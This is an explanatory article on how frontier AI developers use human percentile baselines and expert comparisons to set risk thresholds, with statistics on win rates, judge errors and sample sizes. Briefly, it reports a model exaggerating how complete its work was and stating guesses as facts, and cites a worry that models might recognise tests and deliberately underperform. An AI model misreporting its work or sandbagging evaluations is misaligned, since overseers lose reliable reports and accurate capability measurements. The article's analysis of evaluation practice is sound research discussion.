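# Human percentile baselines as risk thresholds in frontier AI evaluations

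## What does it mean to measure danger by comparison with people?

In AI safety, a human percentile baseline is a set of test scores from a specified group of people, which evaluators use to rank an AI model. Developers use such rankings to judge how dangerous a new model is and what safeguards it needs. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model beat the 90th-percentile score among 57 specialists in machine learning for biology at predicting how RNA sequences behave. Anthropic considered this result, among others, when it decided in September 2026 whether the model could substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon.

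Anthropic placed the model below its danger line for novel biological weapons even though, in the company's words, it "matches the top US labor-market performers" on a biological design task involving RNA. These findings are compatible because Anthropic calls the task "necessary but insufficient" as evidence. An outside review by MCNAIR concluded that the decision rested mostly on sessions with human testers, in which the model showed weak strategic judgement and few ideas of its own. How much the percentile contributed to the decision depends on how evaluators build such a test.

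### From a threat to a test score

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks used as a proxy for a harmful activity that can't be tested safely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), describes the usual procedure. Developers work out how a bad actor could use a model to do severe harm, choose tasks that represent the abilities required, set the level of ability at which misuse becomes possible, and map that level to a measurable score.

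Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through a cybersecurity case in which a decision-maker wants to know whether a model would let ordinary software developers sabotage the power station or waterworks that employs them. These insiders can already program and know the system, so testing the model for either skill would be a waste of effort. They lack the ability to move between machines on the network while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore set the threshold at code that does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

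A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer's published safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. This definition doesn't refer to human performance, but Gekker and colleagues also allow human-relative thresholds, which compare a model with people. Examples are surpassing what attackers can already do, or reaching "high-school level" at finding software flaws. For either kind of threshold, they ask for a reason why a model at that level makes the harm more likely, and a percentile alone doesn't provide one.

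Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same test the model takes. For the RNA task, the baseline came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which has given the problem to 57 people since 2018. Each person received RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, had to predict the scores of further sequences, and then had to design new ones that would score as high as possible. A percentile is the share of the group that a performer scores above, so beating the 90th percentile here means outscoring about 51 of these 57 people, all of whom were good enough at computational biology to be worth testing. This is much harder than outscoring 90% of adults, and it is not the same as outscoring 90% of virologists.

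The RNA score is an indicator, meaning that it counts as evidence about a threshold but isn't part of the threshold's definition. Anthropic's threshold concerns a whole weapons project, from design to dissemination, and sequence design is one early step. The company had set two marks for the mean score on the task, one at the 75th percentile of the human group and one at the score of the group's best member. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both prediction and design. Anthropic treated this as notable and then looked at other evidence.

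Some of that evidence concerned uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic asked biology experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rate that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, for information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Although this is an uplift scale, the other grades compare the model with people: 1 is a junior specialist with a year or two in the field, 3 is a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is a world-leading one. The ratings are also the experts' impressions, whereas a strict uplift trial would give the same task to people with and without the model and measure the difference.

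All these results depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and attempts that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. On the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, up to a million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and eight attempts, while the people had two to three hours. In another condition, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and dropped the comparison with people, who had no such help. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question can also score the same as one that does not know the answer, so for the expert sessions Anthropic mostly used an earlier version of the model without its safety training.

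### Rank, score line and substitution

"As good as an expert" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

A rank places the model within the spread of a human group, as with the 90th percentile of Dyno's 57 people. A score line reduces the group to one number that the model must reach. Anthropic uses a score line for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. The experts who took it averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Despite the wide margin, those two figures don't show whether the best expert would have beaten the model, because a score line leaves out the spread.

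Substitution means that a model can do a person's job. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on substitution. It depends on whether a well-resourced team with the model could finish a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists. No single test can determine this, so evaluators have to judge it from many kinds of evidence, including how the model fails.

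A model can be far above people by rank or score threshold and still be unable to replace them. Anthropic reports, for example, that its recent models have passed the highest human baselines on many of its automated tests of AI research work. It therefore gives these tests little weight in its decisions, and it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. Yet it judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. In daily use inside the company, the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and it exaggerated how complete its work was. The evaluation group METR (2026) similarly judged that the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but was unlikely, with some uncertainty, to be able to automate AI research fully. Much of the gap probably exists because test answers have to be checkable, while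 a good part of a senior researcher's job is deciding what to do when no one can check yet.

Of the three, substitution is closest to actual harm, but it too can miss some risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about a threshold based on that alone. A model might, for instance, help many middling teams a little without replacing anyone.

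### Scales that measure progress

Percentiles entered this field largely through attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale that grades a system by how well it performs and how wide its range of tasks is. "Emerging" systems equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person. The higher grades are based on percentiles. "Competent" begins at the 50th, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

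"Levels of AGI" does not always keep to its own reference group of skilled adults. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw, which compares it with the public rather than with skilled illustrators. The paper adds that many users could get only "Competent" results because writing good prompts took practice. Safety testing has the same two problems: the reference group can shift, and users may get less out of a system than it is capable of.

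Later scales compared systems with a wider group of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0 to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), again from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing systems and people on the same held-out tasks, with the same instructions and tool access. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a system would be rated on each faculty by the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

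Comparing a model with a representative sample of adults is a sensible way to track general ability, but it would be a poor way to judge danger, because so few people have the relevant expertise. On a hard virology test, a competent graduate student and the world's leading virologist would both rank at or near the top of a representative thousand adults. The scale would therefore stop distinguishing between people at the level of skill where a weapons threshold begins.

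That is no criticism of Burnell and colleagues, who set out to describe progress, not harm. They write that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it, and that researchers have yet to establish how the ten faculties relate to real-world performance. Morris and colleagues did link "Expert" systems with job losses and the two highest levels with most concerns about extreme harm, but they presented these links as a sketch, called for a fuller analysis, and stressed that risk also depends on the interface, task, scenario and user. In 2025, Shah and colleagues adopted the 99th-percentile level to define which systems their safety plan should cover. They did not say that severe harm starts at that level, and the original scale would not support that claim.

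### Why evaluators compare with people anyway

The simplest reason to compare a model with people is that the result is easy to understand. The RNA prediction score is a rank correlation between predicted and measured values on unpublished data, and few people outside the field could tell whether a given correlation should worry them. They could, however, understand "better than nine in ten specialists." Gekker and colleagues also require of any threshold that experts looking at the results be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Scores from people who took the same test give those experts a definite point of comparison.

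A weightier reason to compare models with experts is that expertise is scarce. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel chemical and biological weapons, and Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to look for abilities whose absence holds attackers back. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people have the skill to carry out some attack and one person in a million would want to. If skill and intent are independent, the expected number of people with both is 10,000 × 0.000001, or 0.01. If a model then gives the skill to 100 million users, the expected number becomes 100, though no one has become more malicious. On this view, expert level matters because it is the level at which a model starts to undo a shortage that had been protecting everyone. The argument is good where attackers lacked skill, but if they lacked materials, money or a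 laboratory instead, the 100 million users are mostly as harmless as before.

Evaluators also compare AI with people because they have nothing better. An insurer can set premiums from a long record of accidents, but there is no record of catastrophes caused with AI from which to work out what test score precedes one. Developers therefore face what Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which they have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would call for them, because the harms are too severe to wait for one to happen. There is at least a historical record of what skilled people have managed to do and how many of them it took, so evaluators use that instead.

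Comparison with people supports a claim that a model is safe better than a claim that it is dangerous. According to Shah and colleagues, developers typically use dangerous-capability evaluations to show that a model is safe because it lacks an ability that misuse would require, and so needs no special safeguards. That reasoning is sound if the ability really is necessary and the elicitation was thorough. A high score removes this reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since a model can have a necessary ability without making the harm possible. This is how Mythos 5.1 could outscore most of Dyno's specialists and remain below the threshold. In late 2026 the leading models score above many of the human baselines that evaluators have collected, so their developers can no longer argue from inability on those tests. To conclude from the same scores that a model is dangerous,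 they need a different and much stronger inference, which is that a model above human level X poses a risk at level Y.

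## Which safety decisions depend on a comparison with people?

Developers commit in their published safety frameworks to inferring a level of risk from a level of ability, and they revise those frameworks often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had its present form, with two levels called High and Critical, since April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, but in November the company still used those two levels to classify its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the less capable Sol.

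Some of the main thresholds in these frameworks mention people, usually either those a model might help to do harm or those whose work it might do in their place, but none is a percentile. Other thresholds don't mention people, and for those, human scores serve only as evidence.

| Threshold | Wording | Human group | Form of comparison | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Uplift | Filters on dangerous exchanges, vetting for exempt users, security against theft of the model |
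| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A few hundred world-leading specialists | Substitution | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic, automated AI research, first condition | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Anthropic's own research staff | Substitution at up to five times the cost | Logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
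| Anthropic, automated AI research, second condition | "double the rate of progress" | None | Pace against past progress | The same |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | People with basic relevant training | Uplift over the tools of 2021 | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | As useful as a strong engineer assisting every researcher | Mid-career research engineers | Equivalence, against a 2024 baseline | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
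| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Research scientists | Superiority, or pace | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, automated AI research (2025 version) | Full automation of any Google team working to improve AI | Google's AI researchers | Substitution at comparable cost | Safeguards planned in advance for that level |

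### Helping novices and replacing specialists

CB-1 is a threshold for uplift to people with only a basic scientific education. A model could outscore every virologist on a written test and still fall below CB-1 if novices couldn't use its answers to do laboratory work. A model with middling knowledge might cross the threshold if it tutored novices patiently.

Anthropic no longer needs to know precisely whether a model passes CB-1. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it admits that this is hard to say with full confidence, and it treats its recent models as though they had passed. Once the matching safeguards are in place, the company may spend less time on whether a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's High level in biology is similar because it also concerns novices and known threats.

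CB-2 concerns whether AI can substitute for a rare specialist, and the footnotes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* define the comparison fairly exactly. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and the weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Without the AI being assessed, for example if the best available AI dated from 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world.

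That date appears in a footnote, but it matters because it fixes the baseline. If Anthropic compared each new model with what a team could do using last month's model, every release would add a little and none might ever count as replacing anyone. With a fixed baseline, the gains add up. But hardly anyone still works as people did in 2023, so evaluators have to ask people to imagine it. Because no one in Anthropic's exercises does the task without the model, participants have to guess whether they could have, and graders have to guess how many days it would have taken.

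Crossing CB-2 would also require much less of Anthropic than the company recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most worrying threat pathways with policymakers. It recommends that every developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has kept its own plans separate from such recommendations, and it does not promise to meet the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

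### Replacing a research department

The comparison that matters most for Anthropic is between its models and its own staff. A model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it has committed to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Crossing the CB-2 threshold does not trigger that commitment.

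There are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean no more than five times what the staff cost. With a hypothetical staff cost of $1 billion a year, the models would count if they could do all the work for up to $5 billion a year.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy included a lower threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy without an entry-level threshold. The removal matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports whether or not a model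 crosses a threshold. Still, the policy lost its human comparison just as models were approaching it, and Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

The second condition is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year.

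Doubling the speed of research on methods would not double the overall pace of progress. In a year, methods would improve 9-fold, but computing power would still grow only 3-fold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, which is what one and a half normal years would bring. If computing power grew as before, research on methods would have to run at three times its usual speed to double the overall pace. This is why Anthropic distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling progress.

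This difference mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic again placed its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3. If those figures describe research on methods alone, the overall pace would be between 1.45 and 2 times normal on Anthropic's illustrative numbers. If they describe progress as a whole, the range runs from just under the threshold to well over it. Either way, the top of METR's range reaches the threshold, so the objection is hard to dismiss.

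In July, Anthropic added a rule to its policy that steady or slowing progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The rule is reasonable because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress that AI merely sustains may not accelerate. But it also means that Anthropic could come to depend on AI for most of its progress and stay below the threshold, as long as ordinary research was slowing down. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether this had happened, because Anthropic has redacted many of its internal measures of acceleration from the public risk report.

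OpenAI's High threshold is lower than Anthropic's. It requires only that a model help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Critical is closer to Anthropic's threshold because it means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a "superhuman research-scientist" or a sustained fivefold speed-up. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for not defining "superhuman". Models already beat people at many narrow research tasks, so without a criterion the word could apply to them. The speed-up has a numerical definition, but by the time anyone can measure it over several months, the event the threshold was meant to warn of has already happened.

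### Thresholds that name no human group

Under OpenAI's general definitions, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". The Critical level in cybersecurity doesn't compare the model with any group of people, so it doesn't matter whether the best human hackers would be faster or slower. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach that level, the model can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, "without a person guiding each step".

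Google DeepMind's framework combines estimates of added harm with comparisons to people. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. In the 2025 version, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks depended on how much expected harm a model's help would add, while the level for automated research referred to Google's own teams. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The company applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels. Version 3.1 merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research and added "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement and had limited external accountability.

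The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for their models, mainly in terms of capabilities, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The code contains no percentile or expert score, but it describes misuse partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. Like CB-1, this description is about what people can do with a model that they couldn't do before.

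A developer can therefore satisfy the code with human-relative tiers or other tiers. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for the code. The framework's tiers for biological weapons match CB-1 and CB-2, and it also has tiers for harmful manipulation, which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not cover. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range for the second manipulation tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and scores on the test had become too high to distinguish between models.

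Human baselines can still influence decisions under thresholds like these, but only as indicators, which a company can discount without changing its policy.

### Why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, treating it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It based this judgment on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the biological and chemical tests, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 three weeks earlier. Much of the comparison with human experts therefore came from the earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1.

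Those weaknesses included the shortage of new ideas and the poor strategic judgement that MCNAIR also stressed. Anthropic also noted that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, though it almost never invented a citation. It added that the model gave unhedged estimates and drew up plans that ignored users' limits on laboratory space and staff.

These failures count against substitution because a team can rely on a world-leading specialist's judgement, but a team using the model needs someone who can tell that a dose figure was a guess. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. If only the specialist the team lacks could catch the worst errors, the model hasn't replaced that specialist. The argument would weaken if a competent team could find the errors by experiment or with better tools. Anthropic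 reports that better prompting and software around the model helped somewhat, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group, an outside partner. The exercise paired five biologists with PhD-level training with experts in using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of a crop fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

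That sounds close to CB-2, since the threshold describes a well-resourced team of generalists. But there were only five teams, and because all of them had the model, the exercise can't show how close the generalists would have come without it. The specialists were also not among the few hundred best in the world, and a written plan doesn't include the experiments that would reveal a hidden mistake. Anthropic was probably right not to treat this result as settling the matter.

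Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding from the same kind of exercise with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic withheld CB-2 again. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have changed it. His complaint is fair, but working days may be the wrong unit because they measure how much time the model saves. A model can save a team weeks of reading and still leave it just as dependent on a rare specialist for the decisions that matter.

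Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards that it had already given to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the generally available versions of its Mythos models. These safeguards restrict some legitimate but risky research as well as weapons work. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 is also to extend strong protections to a wider range of uses, so users of Opus 5.5 already face many of the restrictions they would face if the model were judged to have crossed that threshold.

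The CB-2 decision therefore depended mainly on comparing the model with people, but more through a judgement about how it fails relative to an expert than through test scores. The decision on automated research also relied more on judgement than on test scores. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 "far from substituting" for its scientists and engineers and saw no sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI. For Mythos 5.1, which Opus 5.5 roughly matched in this area, the most important evidence had been the staff's experience of working with the model. Staff know the job better than test designers do, but they are also the people the model would replace, and they work for the company that would have to act if the model crossed the threshold.

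Outside testing only partly checks this. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks, and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own, but METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

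### How OpenAI classified GPT-6.2

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, according to the company's card as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sol received the same ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but fell short of High in self-improvement.

Comparison with people matters least to the cyber rating, because the Critical level depends on what a model can do unaided to well-protected systems. OpenAI also used a different standard of proof from the one Anthropic used for CB-2, and that choice can matter as much as how the model compares with an expert. When OpenAI first announced that a model might be at the Critical level, it cited test results and expert assessments and concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. Anthropic judged, "with some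 uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. If Anthropic had asked whether it could rule CB-2 out, the same evidence might have led to the opposite label.

Because of the cyber rating, OpenAI added several safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in September. The company isolated the model more strictly internally, encrypted its saved versions, began monitoring all the model's work, including its written reasoning, and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors outside customers' use for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model has tools. These measures address a model acting on its own as well as misuse by users, which makes sense for a threshold about working without human guidance.

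In biology, the definition refers to people as the novices a model might help. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2's scores had fallen slightly on the tests for the High level and risen slightly on those for Critical. OpenAI still rated both models High. Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved Critical but was not confident of this, and worried that the models might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If they did, comparing their scores with human scores would make them look less dangerous than they are.

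The self-improvement rating depends most directly on a human comparison, because the threshold that separates Astra from Sol is the usefulness of an imagined mid-career engineer. OpenAI defines the level by a model's effect on its researchers' work, compared with how they worked in 2024, so outscoring such engineers on a test would not be enough to establish Astra's rating. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at this level. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting that Astra had reached it, but did not expect the added monitoring and alignment checks to be enough in a case where it mattered most.

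OpenAI's High level describes a very good assistant for each researcher, while Anthropic's threshold describes replacing them all or doubling the pace of progress. A single model could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second, so Astra's rating does not mean that it is more capable at AI research than the Claude models that Anthropic left below its own threshold.

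## How is a model's percentile calculated, and how far can it be trusted?

A model's percentile is the share of people it outscores on the same test. This is easy to calculate, but the result depends heavily on whom the evaluators recruit, what conditions they set, and how well a small group represents the larger population.

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a tabletop detective game into a reasoning test with 37 questions about 11 cases. For the human baseline, they recruited five computer science undergraduates at University College London with good English, and mentioned detective cases in the advertisement to attract people who would try hard. Any percentile from the study therefore compares a model with students like these, not with detectives or the general public.

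The students could read at their own pace and take notes. They earned the London Living Wage for their time, so they had no reason to rush, and the best scorer on each case earned double. Students and models read the same introduction and clues, and answered the case questions again after each new location. An AI grader marked all the answers from 0 to 3. Leelawat and Griffin had checked this grader against five human markers on a set of sample answers. It gave the same grade as a human marker 87.4% of the time, and the human markers agreed with one another 88.6% of the time.

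The students averaged 1.43 and the best of them scored 1.80. GPT-5 scored 2.10, so a simple count would put it above 100% of the group. Leelawat and Griffin instead assumed that human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile. They then repeatedly resampled the students, the questions and the model's runs to see how much the estimate changed, and concluded with 95% confidence that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. They estimated that GPT-4.1, which scored close to the students' average, was at the 53rd percentile, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 91, so wide that the study could hardly place the model.

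### Turning a win rate into a percentile

When a test has no answer key, as with essays or arguments, evaluators show judges pairs of outputs, one from the model and one from a person. The evaluators then report a win rate, the probability that judges prefer the model's output to a randomly chosen person's.

A model's win rate is the average percentile of its outputs. Suppose a model writes three essays and judges compare each with the same ten human essays. If the model's essays beat nine, eight and four of them, their percentiles are 90, 80 and 40, which average 70. The model wins 21 of the 30 comparisons, so its win rate is also 70%.

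However, the average percentile of a model's outputs can differ from the percentile of its average output. Suppose the quality of human outputs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's outputs have a mean of d and the same spread. The difference between a random model output and a random human output then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The model wins whenever this difference is above zero, so

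win rate = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a win rate of 82%, d / √2 has to be 0.915, so d is 1.29. An output 1.29 standard deviations above the human mean is better than about 90% of human outputs. For a win rate of 95%, d is 2.33, which is the 99th percentile.

If the model's outputs are all equally good, only the human outputs vary and the √2 drops out. An 82% win rate then puts the model at the 82nd percentile. The two answers differ because a model with uneven outputs loses some comparisons with its weaker ones, so it needs a higher average quality to reach the same win rate.

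Ranking the model among people, rather than among their outputs, also requires accounting for variation within each person's work. Suppose this variation makes up half the variance in human outputs. People's own averages then have a standard deviation of only √0.5, or 0.71, so a model 1.29 above the mean is 1.83 of these smaller standard deviations above it, at about the 97th percentile. An 82% win rate can therefore correspond to the 82nd, 90th or 97th percentile, depending on assumptions that evaluators can check only by collecting several outputs from each person and from the model. Evaluators who only want to know how often a reader would prefer the model's text can use the win rate directly.

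### When judges make mistakes

Judges sometimes pick the worse output, and this distorts the win rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the arithmetic for AI judges, which many evaluators now use because they are cheap. Let W be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the model's output. If the judge recognises a true win with probability a and a true loss with probability b, then

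measured win rate = W × a + (1 − W) × (1 − b).

When a and b are equal, the judge's mistakes pull the measured win rate towards 50%, because the side that wins more often has more wins that can be misjudged as losses. If the judge is right 85% of the time, a true win rate of 96% is measured as 82%. Under the equal-spread assumption, an evaluator who didn't correct for these mistakes would put the model at the 90th percentile instead of the 99th.

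A judge's unequal error rates can make the result too high or too low. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, overestimated the true win rate of Claude 4 Opus. In another setting, the judge correctly identified 64% of true wins and 50% of true losses, so it would give any model a win rate between 50% and 64%, whatever the model's true win rate.

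Evaluators can reverse the distortion if they know the judge's error rates, which they estimate by having people label some of the same comparisons. Rearranging the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, gives

W = (measured win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

The correction magnifies measurement errors when the judge is poor. For the judge with rates of 64% and 50%, the denominator is 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of about seven percentage points in the corrected rate.

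It can also fail when evaluators measure the judge's errors on one kind of output and apply them to another. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from a standard exam for AI models. One judge was barely better than chance at telling a Gemma model's right answers from its wrong ones, but noticeably better with a Qwen model's answers. Using one set of error rates for two models ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. The same problem can arise when comparing a model with a person, because a judge checked only on AI-written text may misread human writing. Some automated graders are also known to favour models from their own family.

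### How many people are enough?

A percentile based on a small group looks more precise than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, a test of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for its models.

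Suppose a model outscored all 12 experts. If a share s of all such experts are better than the model, the chance that 12 picked at random would all be worse is (1 − s)^12. When s is 22%, that chance is about 5%. So at 95% confidence, up to 22% of such experts could still be better than the model, which might be only at the 78th percentile. To lower that limit to 5%, the model would have to outscore 59 out of 59 experts, and to lower it to 1%, 299 out of 299. For larger groups, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of experts, provided the model beats them all.

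OpenAI's threshold has the same weakness. The 80th percentile of 12 people is close to the third-best score, so it depends largely on one or two experts. In a random sample of 12, the third-best person could be anywhere from about the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all such experts (again at 95% confidence). A model that just passes this threshold may therefore be well above most experts or about level with the typical one.

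Even with 57 people in Dyno's RNA group, a model's percentile has a wide margin of error. If a model outscores 51 of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly the 79th percentile to the 95th. The group's best score, which Anthropic used as its upper mark, is even less stable. If Dyno tested another 57 people from the same pool, there would be an even chance that at least one would beat it. Burnell and colleagues caution that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, and that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

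By the same reasoning, beating all five students in the detective study shows only that no more than about 45% of such students would do better. This is a much weaker result than the 98th percentile, or even the cautious 86th. Those higher percentiles depend on assuming that scores are normally distributed, which let Leelawat and Griffin estimate how rare a score of 2.10 would be even though no student had reached it. The assumption may well be reasonable, but five scores are far too few to test it.

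Recruiting more people can't make up for having too few tasks. In the detective study, the choice of questions added about as much uncertainty as the choice of students. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared an AI with contestants on three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The AI had an advantage on only one. Its standing changed sharply from task to task, while the average contestant's score barely changed, so a comparison based on a single task would have depended heavily on which task was chosen.

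### Which people?

These intervals also assume that evaluators pick people at random from the group they care about, which they can rarely do. Testing more people from a different group only gives a more precise estimate of the model's percentile within that group.

A model's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. Suppose a model is at the 90th percentile of crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. If specialists score 1.5 standard deviations higher on average with the same spread, the same model is at about the 41st percentile of specialists.

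Even within a single event, a percentile can depend heavily on which teams are counted. In one hacking contest, 403 teams registered but only 158 solved any challenges. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), the best AI team was in the top 5% of registered teams, but in the top 13% of those that had solved at least one challenge. It ranked about 20th in both cases. The 5% figure includes 245 teams that solved nothing, some of which may never have seriously tried.

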